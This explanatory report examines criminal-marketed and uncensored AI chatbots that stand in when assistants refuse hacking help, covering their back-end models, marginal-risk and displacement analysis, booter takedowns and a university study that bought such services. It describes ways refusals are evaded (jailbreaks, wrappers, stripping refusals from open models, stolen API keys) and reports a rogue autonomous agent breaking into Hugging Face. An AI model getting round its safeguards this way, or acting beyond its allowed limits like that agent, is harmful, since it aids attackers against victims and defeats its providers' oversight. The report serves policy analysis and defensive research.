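# Uncensored and criminal-marketed AI models as substitutes for refused hacking help

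## What people turn to when an AI assistant refuses

A frontier assistant is an AI assistant that runs on one of the most capable models of its time and comes with safeguards. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. These assistants answer most questions about computer security but refuse some, mainly those that would help a person break into a system. A user who is refused can give up or turn to a substitute: another AI model, a ready-made script, a hired service, or their own work. Since 2023, sellers on hacking forums have advertised chatbots to these users.

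A penetration tester, a student and an offender might each ask an AI assistant for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a publicly known flaw in common server software to break in. The tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission to find weak points, wants to prove that a client's server lacks the fix. The student wants to use it on a practice machine at home, and the offender wants to use it on strangers' servers. All three need the same code and can ask for it in the same words. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which the wording of a request can't establish because anyone can claim permission.

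The developers acknowledge the difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even milder example, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone about to repair the software or attack it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone. In their example, two requests for the same actions in a company's cloud storage begin with different sentences. Three frontier models refused one and carried out the other.

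Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose that developers disregard a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content. Their framework rates a request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. Finding flaws in a codebase and writing exploits for them counts as a "meaningful contribution", because it does the main technical work but leaves the attacker some further steps. The rating covers everyone who might send a request and can't be used to identify the offenders among them, so a policy based on it will turn away some testers or help some offenders, depending on where the developer draws the line.

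### Refusal by training and by filter

A refusal can come from alignment, which happens in training, or from guardrails, which work in real time, according to Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco. In the usual alignment procedure described by Linder and colleagues, the developer writes a detailed policy and then trains the model on examples that people or other models have produced from it. The tendency to refuse is then part of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the user receives a refusal in the model's own words.

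A filter is a separate program that reads the exchange and stops it. The security researcher Helton ran into one in April 2026, when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of the version-control program git (Helton 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). He got an error notice that cited restrictions on cyber content and pointed him to a form for requesting an exception.

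Because the filter is separate from the model, a provider can loosen it for some customers without changing the model. OpenAI does this with GPT-5.5, whose classifier (the program that sorts requests into allowed and suspicious) refuses vetted defenders less often. In this report, "verified access" means any scheme that gives identity-checked professionals fewer refusals than the general public.

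In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed exploiting vulnerabilities among the activities that have legitimate defensive uses but were blocked by default. Ransomware development was in a stricter category that verification did not unlock. Under the 6 October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, exploit development on the newest models requires Red Team Access, a tier that only organisations can apply for. A tester at an established firm can therefore get approval, but a student working alone cannot, and so has the same reason as an offender to look elsewhere.

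Some users stay with the same assistant and try a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Talos likens this to an arms race, in which people keep finding new jailbreaks and developers keep strengthening the guardrails.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted, meaning they run on computers that the provider controls. The provider can therefore filter requests, look for patterns across many conversations and close accounts. Anthropic describes its safeguards as layers, from policy and training to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. The provider can still act after misjudging the first request. An offender who gets one exploit out of a hosted assistant may lose the account a week later, once the pattern of use is clear.

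Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machine and alter them. The original developer does not see the requests and has no account to close. The download includes the model's trained refusals but not the filters on the developer's servers, and the user can train the refusals away. This lack of oversight is the concern behind CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company can also host an open-weight model for paying customers, in which case the company sees what they ask.

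Running a model privately can mean settling for worse results. Talos notes that larger models generally perform better but need more computing resources, which a user with one ordinary computer does not have. Many people who could in principle run a strong open-weight model will instead run a weak one, or pay somebody else to run the strong one.

### The families of AI substitute

Criminal chatbots are those that sellers advertise to offenders as free of restrictions. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market that has subscriptions and support channels, like ordinary software, but is far less stable. Rapid7 sells security services and so has a commercial interest in the threat appearing serious, but its account is fairly skeptical. It found some useful products among many that were short-lived, deceptive or overpriced.

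A service's back-end model is the language model that produces its answers. Few sellers appear to have built their own. Many criminal chatbots are wrappers, which pass the user's request to someone else's model with added instructions and are sold under a new name. In Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), Oleg Skulkin, who heads a threat intelligence portal at the Russian security company BI.ZONE, divides the offers into resellers of access to several models, services that claim their own model (usually an adapted open one), and platforms specialised in work such as phishing or exploits. He puts standard subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month and premium ones at $200 to $350.

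Open-weight models are free to download, but Skulkin says people pay for a finished service because most of them are beginners, and it spares them the trouble of getting round a model's safeguards or running one on their own hardware. Sellers also promise anonymous registration and no stored data. Buyers can do little to check the promise about data, and if the service is a wrapper around a hosted commercial model, their requests reach that model's provider anyway.

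Two kinds of open-weight model also matter for hacking. An uncensored model is one that was trained without refusals or has had them removed. Talos reports that such models are easy to find, and that researchers have published ways of retraining an existing model to remove its refusals. A security-tuned model has had further training on security material, for tasks such as penetration testing. A model can be both. WhiteRabbitNeo, which its makers offer as an uncensored model for security teams, supports offensive and defensive work, and Talos found that it is also popular with criminals. Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything about security. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the Russian company Solar, similarly told Vedomosti that a lack of restrictions does not by itself make a criminal chatbot more capable.

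Resold access is the use of a frontier model through stolen credentials, shared accounts or an unauthorised reseller. Rapid7 considers this trade underappreciated. Thieves sell logins to AI services and API keys, the codes a provider uses to identify a customer's software and bill for its use. The buyer gets the capable model, someone else pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. A stolen account does not remove the refusals, because the model has the same training and the filter still screens the traffic, unless the victim had verified access. Resold access is therefore most useful to people who have lost an account or do not want to open one in their own name. A user who left because of a refusal will usually need a jailbreak as well.

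The families overlap. A criminal chatbot may run on an open-weight model or on a commercial one that the seller accesses with a stolen key, and the buyer cannot tell which from its name.

### Substitutes that are not AI

People broke into computers long before they could ask a chatbot for help, and they can still use the older methods. Many known flaws have published, working exploits that offenders, students and security testers can all find with a search engine. Linder and colleagues recognize in their framework that when a request involves little technical complexity, an answer may give the user hardly anything that an internet search would not.

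Forum members also sell finished malicious software and services for hire. The man who later created WormGPT, the first widely known criminal chatbot, was one of these sellers. According to Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the investigative reporter Brian Krebs, WormGPT's creator began selling a data-stealing program on a hacking forum in August 2022, and he also sold a service that disguised the code of other sellers' malware so that their customers could not copy it.

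### WormGPT, FraudGPT and the reuse of a name

WormGPT's creator, known as "Last", started work on it in February 2023, announced it in March and put it on sale in June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), an analysis for the network security company Cato Networks. (Trustwave, another security company, gives the start date as March 2021, which is probably a slip.) WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters that was already old when WormGPT went on sale. Access cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. It was advertised as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal purposes.

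A 23-year-old Portuguese programmer called Last gave Krebs an interview that summer. He counted about 200 paying customers. He conceded that a tester would see no difference between WormGPT and any other uncensored model, or a jailbroken ChatGPT, and claimed only that its data set was larger. By then he had begun to restrict some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, and wanted the service to pass as uncensored rather than criminal, but he still promised on the forums that it could produce malware that antivirus programs would miss. Krebs published the story on 8 August 2023. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers cited the media attention.

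According to Trustwave, a seller had meanwhile begun advertising FraudGPT by 22 July 2023, using the same nickname on every board but asking different prices, from $90 to $200 a month. The seller claimed thousands of sales, which no outsider could verify.

Sellers kept using the name WormGPT after the closure. Simonovich found one seller offering a "WormGPT" on BreachForums, a forum for stolen data, in October 2024 and a different seller doing so in February 2025. According to highload.tech's *Хакери модифікували GPT для розробки шкідливих скриптів та проведення фішингових атак*, a "WormGPT 4" followed in September 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. The trade press now uses "WormGPTs" for a class of tools, which CyberScoop says sellers put together mostly from open-source models. Rapid7 also treats the name as generic and says that the modern versions share no code with the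 original. A finding about "WormGPT" is therefore of little use without a date and a seller, and results from 2023 do not carry over to a 2025 product with the same name.

### Two questions

A frontier assistant that answers a request for hacking help may well give the offender uplift, an improvement in success or speed over working without AI. But an offender who is refused can still turn to substitutes. The marginal risk is the harm that answering adds beyond what the same people would do with those substitutes. An assistant adds little by writing an exploit if a quick search would find a published one, but it may add a great deal if its code works and the code from other available chatbots fails.

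Displacement occurs when a blocked user moves to another tool, target or method instead of giving up. Developers expect some of it. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says the model should always tell users what it cannot help with in a given setting so that they can look for help elsewhere. Displacement may leave a defender with a weaker tool or cause a delay in an emergency. It may also be worse for the public if an offender leaves a service whose provider could have noticed him and continues with a model that nobody monitors.

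In July 2026, an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, argued that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, concluded that providers should keep the safeguards but change who can bypass them.

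## How to reason about marginal risk and displacement

Judging whether a refusal does any good requires estimating the marginal risk of answering. Researchers set out a method for such estimates in the debate over whether companies should publish open-weight models.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their example is a language model that provides accurate information about dangerous pathogens, when the same information is on the public internet. Most of the 25 authors work at universities, but a few work at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, and so have a stake in how that risk is judged.

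Their method has six steps, which they try out on automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing.
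3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. Dark-web sellers advertised tools for it, but nobody could tell whether these ran on open models.
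5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the new risk. Language models had already extended the coverage of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain suspicious files.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

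They concluded that open models added little risk in this area as of February 2024. But when they applied the same steps to sexual images altered without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk and poor defences. They also warned against lumping different threats together as "cybersecurity", because writing malware, for example, needs its own analysis. Refusals should also be analysed by type, because a request for an exploit that is already published and a request to find an unknown flaw have very different substitutes.

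Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They considered those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Their own finding of low risk also rested largely on a lack of evidence, and their assumption about better models has quickly become outdated. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This does not refute a finding about open models, since Astra is not open-weight, but it does mean that a frontier assistant could now give an attacker far more than a fuzzer can.

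Kapoor and colleagues ask what risk an open model adds when closed models already exist. A provider deciding whether to refuse a request has to ask instead what risk its assistant adds when open models, criminal chatbots and published exploits already exist. The steps are the same, but the existing risk now includes all the substitutes. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines of this kind, and they warn against assuming that a closed model is safe because it has safeguards, since people get round those too.

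The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal risk assessment. An assistant that writes working exploits adds a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but perhaps very little compared with last month's best open model. If every developer uses the others' latest releases as its baseline, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. A developer that releases an open model can later stop distributing it, but cannot take back the copies people already have.

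### Clauses on other developers' releases

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both allow for this kind of comparison. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, at which a model needs extra safeguards. Its marginal risk clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI also considers other companies' models in ordinary release decisions, where these three conditions do not apply. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments"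 when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

According to Fortune (2025), critics objected to the clause when it appeared. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer, but almost any safeguard meets that requirement if the other developer has published an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove. The clause also covers only frontier developers, so a new criminal chatbot would not trigger it, though a strong open-weight release probably would. One benefit is that OpenAI must announce a relaxation that a company under competitive pressure might prefer to make quietly.

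The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. The company was still using the framework in September, when it classed Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, gives more weight to what competitors do than earlier versions did. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest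 protections set the pace.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total, which makes a rise in total risk harder to overlook but does not prevent it.

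*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the February 2026 version by the research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. GovAI still prefers honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't follow.

Neither policy determines whether an assistant should refuse a particular request for an exploit. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, with no separate threshold for hacking. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, but only for severe harm, and a break-in at one small company falls well below that threshold.

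### Futility, friction and backfire

The argument that refusing is futile is strongest for routine tasks. If an offender can find a published exploit that works as well as the assistant's, the refusal delays him by only a few minutes. Refusing a penetration tester may set her back more, because she cannot always send a client's data to an unfamiliar service. Once an open model can do a task well, refusing that task becomes permanently less effective, because nobody can withdraw the model after its release.

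Refusing to help is futile only if a substitute works as well and refused users will turn to it. The existence of a substitute does not establish either condition. Futility also has to be judged task by task, because a frontier model may be able to do things that open models cannot yet do.

The argument for friction is that refusals can be useful without stopping everyone. A substitute may cost money, turn out to be a fraud or produce code that fails, and a half-hearted offender may give up at any of these points. According to Skulkin, most customers of criminal AI services are beginners, who would struggle to fix a tool that doesn't work. But the people who give up may be those who would have done the least damage. A ransomware group can spare a day to set up an open model. If a few persistent groups cause most of the harm, refusals could turn away most offenders and still prevent little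 of it.

Refusing could also backfire if it moves an offender from a hosted assistant to a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI's framework treats monitoring as a safeguard because, even where a model gives harmful help, the company may be able to stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Police have likewise benefited from monitoring. When the criminal market AlphaBay closed, many of its users moved to another market, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. Refusals also take help away from defenders, as Hugging Face found when it needed to analyse an attack.

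Monitoring, like refusing, requires the provider to tell attackers from defenders, however. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching for vulnerabilities with a closed model is not necessarily misuse. The provider has more evidence after fifty requests than after one, but by then the offender may have what he needs. A provider that refuses can also investigate the requests it turned down. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its frontier models in most external settings. Broad coverage helps, but the backfire argument also depends on the provider recognising an attack and stopping it in time.

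### The comparison in numbers

A simple model shows which facts the three arguments depend on. In it, a group of offenders all ask a frontier assistant for help with a break-in. An offender's chance of success is pF with the assistant, pS with a substitute model and p0 with no AI. A share s of refused offenders switch to a substitute, and the provider has a chance d of detecting and stopping an offender who is misusing the assistant.

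If the assistant answers, an offender succeeds only if the provider does not stop him, so his chance is pF(1 − d). If it refuses, a share s have the chance pS and the remaining 1 − s have the chance p0. Refusing therefore lowers harm when

pF(1 − d) > s·pS + (1 − s)·p0

Suppose there are 1,000 offenders, with pF at 0.10 and p0 at 0.03. These numbers and the others in the table are invented to show how the comparison works.

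| Invented case | pS | s | d | Successes if the assistant answers | Successes if it refuses | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak substitute, half switch | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 35 | 65 fewer |
| Strong substitute, all switch | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 fewer |
| Strong substitute, all switch, provider stops half | 0.09 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 90 | 40 more |

With the weak substitute, 500 offenders switch and 20 of them succeed, while 15 of the other 500 succeed without AI. Refusing therefore leads to 35 successes instead of 100. With the strong substitute, all 1,000 switch and 90 succeed, so refusing prevents only 10 successes. If the provider would have stopped half of the offenders, answering leads to 50 successes and refusing to 90.

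Without detection, the benefit of refusing can also be written as s(pF − pS) + (1 − s)(pF − p0). The first term is the drop in successes among offenders who switch to a worse model, and the second is the drop among those left without AI. In the weak-substitute case, these account for 30 and 35 of the 65 prevented successes. Refusing is futile only if both terms are close to zero. Refusals can therefore be worthwhile even if every offender switches, as long as the substitute is poor, or if the substitute is excellent but many offenders don't switch to it.

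Detection matters more as substitutes improve. With the strong substitute, answering does less harm than refusing if the provider stops more than 10% of offenders, but with the weak one the provider would have to stop more than 65%.

The figure of 40 additional successes holds only if the stopped offenders give up. Someone who loses his account can turn to a substitute, just as a refused user can. If all 500 stopped offenders did so, another 45 would succeed, for a total of 95 against 90 under refusal. Refusing would then prevent 5 successes instead of adding 40. With these numbers, refusing leads to fewer successes only if about nine in ten or more of the stopped offenders carry on with a substitute. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger if the provider can identify the offender to the police or warn the victim than if it can only close an account.

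The model also gives every break-in the same weight, whether the victim is a hospital or a hobby website. It keeps the number of offenders fixed, although a helpful assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. Finally, it assumes that no one gets past the refusals. If one in five offenders did so with a jailbreak, the number of prevented successes would fall from 65 to 52.

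Refusals also cost legitimate users, and that loss belongs in a separate term. Let N be the number of offenders, h the average harm from a successful break-in, M the number of legitimate users whom the assistant refuses and c the average loss to each. Refusing is worth its cost when

N·h·[pF(1 − d) − s·pS − (1 − s)·p0] > M·c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each break-in does $50,000 of damage and that the assistant refuses 20,000 legitimate users, who lose $100 each, or $2 million in total. With the weak substitute, refusing prevents $3.25 million of damage and is worth it. With the strong one, it prevents $500,000 of damage, so it still reduces crime but costs more than it saves. Where monitoring makes refusing counterproductive, refusing causes extra break-ins as well as the legitimate users' loss.

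The average loss is hard to estimate because a tester may lose an hour, while a company under attack may lose far more. Verified access is meant to lower M without helping offenders, and it works to the extent that the provider can tell legitimate users from offenders.

### What criminologists have found about displacement

Nobody can look up s, but criminologists have spent decades studying the same question of whether offenders just commit a crime elsewhere when someone makes it harder to commit. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product so that crime takes more effort or carries more risk, such as by adding better locks or street lighting.

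Guerette and Bowers found 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement, with 574 observations in total. They saw displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefit. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of the overall outcome, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

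The 26% figure is the share of observations with signs of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it would be a mistake to use it as s in the inequality. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and readers should treat the results as a general guide. An evaluation can also miss displacement to a place or type of crime it did not cover.

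In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a later review of police operations in particular areas, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly found displacement "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits more likely. Crime also fell in most of the surrounding areas they examined, although they could not test that result statistically. These reviews count against the assumption that blocked offenders always go elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about offenders who can reach an alternative from their computer.

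### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Booters are closer to the AI case. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's server or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One of the booters soon returned at a new address.

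Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when they seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized 11 more, nine of which they had already taken down. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using traffic to the seized sites, several independent records of attacks, and messages on forums and Telegram. Some of these researchers had helped the police with the operation, which makes their rather modest verdict on it more credible.

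After the first seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never came back. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name, but their new sites attracted 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and then recovered within about six weeks. Part of that drop may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. After the May seizures, all 11 booters returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

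This is good evidence for friction and also shows its limits. Many customers did not follow their booter to its new address, yet the attacks soon returned to their earlier level. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken over the business or that users may have found other services and methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. So s in the inequality should weight people by the harm they do, not just count them. If the 20% of offenders who persist carry out 80% of the attacks, the relevant share is closer to 80%.

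The researchers could also follow visitors from one seized site to another. About 75% of internet addresses appeared at only one site and 25% at several, so at least some customers knew of more than one booter. The other 75% did not necessarily give up, because the police page recorded visits only to seized sites and the police's own decoys. Someone who went straight to a working competitor would have disappeared from the data.

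Smaller booters often resell attacks from larger ones, much as a wrapper resells the output of someone else's model. In the week after the first seizures, automated requests to the seized booters fell by about 80%. Blocking a supplier can therefore disrupt other services that aren't publicly linked to it, at least until those services find a replacement.

Warnings to potential customers have sometimes worked for longer than seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared how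 several kinds of police intervention, including arrests and website takedowns, affected the market.

In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the later takedowns, the Cambridge researchers conclude that police probably cannot eliminate booters for good. They would still count it as a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and gamers and became niche services for committed criminals. A provider could defend refusals the same way if casual users cause enough of the harm to make turning them away worthwhile.

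### How far the analogy holds

The booter studies are more useful for estimating how many people switch than how well they do afterwards. One booter is much like another, so a customer who finds a new one loses little. AI models differ far more, so if an offender's only alternative is a criminal chatbot that writes broken code, refusing can prevent harm even if everyone switches. Tests of those chatbots and the gap between open and frontier models therefore matter as much as any findings from criminology.

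A refused user may also find it easier to persist than a booter customer does, because the assistant is still available and he can reword the request or open another program at once. A burglar who finds a street better protected, by contrast, has to travel to a new one and get to know it. Displacement after a refusal is therefore likely to be more common than you would expect from reviews of situational crime prevention, at least among people who already know of an alternative.

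Police action also carries a threat of arrest, while an assistant's refusal gives an offender little reason to fear the police. After the first seizures, some booter operators left the market, and people on the hacking forum Hack Forums became more likely to talk about the risk of arrest. Closing an offender's account, or telling him that the provider reports serious misuse, might deter him more than a refusal alone, but the booter studies did not test that.

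Open models keep improving, whereas the houses a deterred burglar might turn to do not become easier to burgle every few months. A refusal that prevents many computer break-ins one year may prevent few the next, so a provider would have to repeat the comparison as new models appear.

Closing a booter also harms almost nobody with a good reason to use it. Operators may claim to offer stress tests, but people overwhelmingly use booters for illegal attacks. AI assistants have many legitimate users, so even if a refusal policy achieved as much as the booter takedowns, the harm to those users would offset some of the benefit.

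## The university study that bought and tested criminal chatbots in 2023

In 2023, four researchers at Indiana University Bloomington set out to buy the criminal chatbots then on sale and test their output. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe their paper, *Malla*, as the first systematic study of the trade. The title is their abbreviation of "malicious LLM applications", where LLM stands for large language model. They released a preprint in January 2024 and presented the final version that August at the USENIX Security Symposium.

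### Fourteen services in 13,353 listings

The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 keywords related to language models and found 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to filter the listings and then checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a criminal chatbot. Eleven sellers, one of whom posted 11 of the listings, offered 14 services between them. The first listing, for CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023. The number rose from two to 12 in July and August, around the time WormGPT was in the news.

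The other 198 of the study's 212 chatbots were free public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can give an existing model custom instructions and share the result. The researchers found 749 candidates by keyword and ran their descriptions through a program that detects unsuitable text, which flagged 571. They asked each of the 571 for malware, phishing emails and phishing pages, making every request three times. A project counted as malicious if at least one of the three answers to a request was usable. Of the 198 that met this standard, 184 could produce malicious code, 80 could produce phishing emails and 31 could produce phishing pages.

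That is a low bar, and the 198 are best understood as chatbots that would sometimes comply. People had used the malicious projects on FlowGPT about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 for 100 randomly chosen other projects. But a few popular projects can raise an average a lot, and the platform's counter does not record what people asked for, so these figures don't show whether offenders relied on the chatbots.

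### Paying and receiving nothing

Buying from criminals raises ethical problems, so the researchers agreed on rules with their university's review board. They always asked for a free trial copy first and did not try to identify sellers. They got two services for free and bought seven.

The researchers did not obtain the other five chatbots. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT became alarmed when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell. They did not obtain DarkBARD either.

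Fraud is a more likely explanation for the researchers' failure to get access than sellers' suspicions about them. Some sellers did suspect that the researchers worked in security, so a real offender might have had better luck. But the WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT websites all promised to email access automatically after payment, so a seller's suspicions probably made little difference. Forum users also complained that they had paid for WormGPT and received nothing.

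The "WormGPT" shop that the researchers paid may not have been selling the original. Its page advertised "WormGPT v4", a name that Rapid7 attributes to copycats, for €109 a month, whereas the original had cost €60 to €100. Lin and colleagues treat the two as one service.

Eight of the 14 services charged a monthly subscription, and the researchers obtained only three of those. They obtained all of the other six, which charged by the message, took a single payment or accepted a forum's own tokens. The study therefore has no test results for the best-known services or for the most expensive one, BLACKHATGPT at $199 a month. The results cover only services that sellers delivered, so they overstate what an average customer could expect for the money.

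### How the researchers identified the back-end models

The researchers could identify the back-end model of some products. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which named the OpenAI models they called. BadGPT and EscapeGPT ran on websites, so the researchers recorded the traffic between their own computer and each service. EscapeGPT's traffic included the name of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a setting for a jailbreak. XXXGPT had a demonstration copy on Poe, where the page listed the model. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak texts with no model of their own.

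The evidence was weaker for DarkGPT, whose chat page only claimed that it used an OpenAI model, and for FreedomGPT, whose public code linked to an open-weight model. To check these two and EscapeGPT, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a model by its writing. They gave 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models many times and collected 15,114 responses. They then converted the text and code in each response into numbers, from which a neural network learned which patterns belonged to which model. On responses it had not seen, the classifier had a precision of 0.87, meaning 87% of its attributions to a model were right, and a recall of 0.87, meaning it recognised 87% of a model's responses.

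The classifier's results matched the other clues for all three services. This agreement is more convincing than the classifier's results alone, because the classifier would have assigned any output to one of its six candidate models, even if a different model had produced it.

| Service obtained | Price in 2023 | Back-end model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic |
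| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 in the tests | Product was a jailbreak text |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Own claim and classifier |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic and classifier |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | Source code |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Download link and classifier |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | GPT-3.5 in the tests | Product was a jailbreak text |
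| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | Source code |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page |

Eight of the nine services thus depended on OpenAI, as did most of the free projects. Among the free projects, 174 used GPT-3.5, six used GPT-4, 16 used Anthropic's Claude models, and two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model. When the preprint came out, Iyer (2024) covered it under the headline *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models, Researchers Find OpenAI Models Power Malicious Services*.

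Lin and colleagues call Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 "uncensored", which can mislead readers into thinking they were open-weight models. They were older models hosted by OpenAI that answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed users' prompts on to these models, so someone whom ChatGPT had refused could go to a criminal seller and end up using an earlier OpenAI product. Only FreedomGPT ran on an open-weight model.

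Because of this dependence, OpenAI could have cut off most of these services, and it did cut off three, apparently without meaning to. In July 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would retire its older models, citing a change of product focus and the need to make better use of its computing capacity. According to the security company SOCRadar, a seller was offering Evil-GPT as the best alternative to WormGPT on 9 August, the day after WormGPT closed. OpenAI had already published the end date for Evil-GPT's back-end model. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI switched off both Davinci models, so Evil-GPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT could no longer work as sold.

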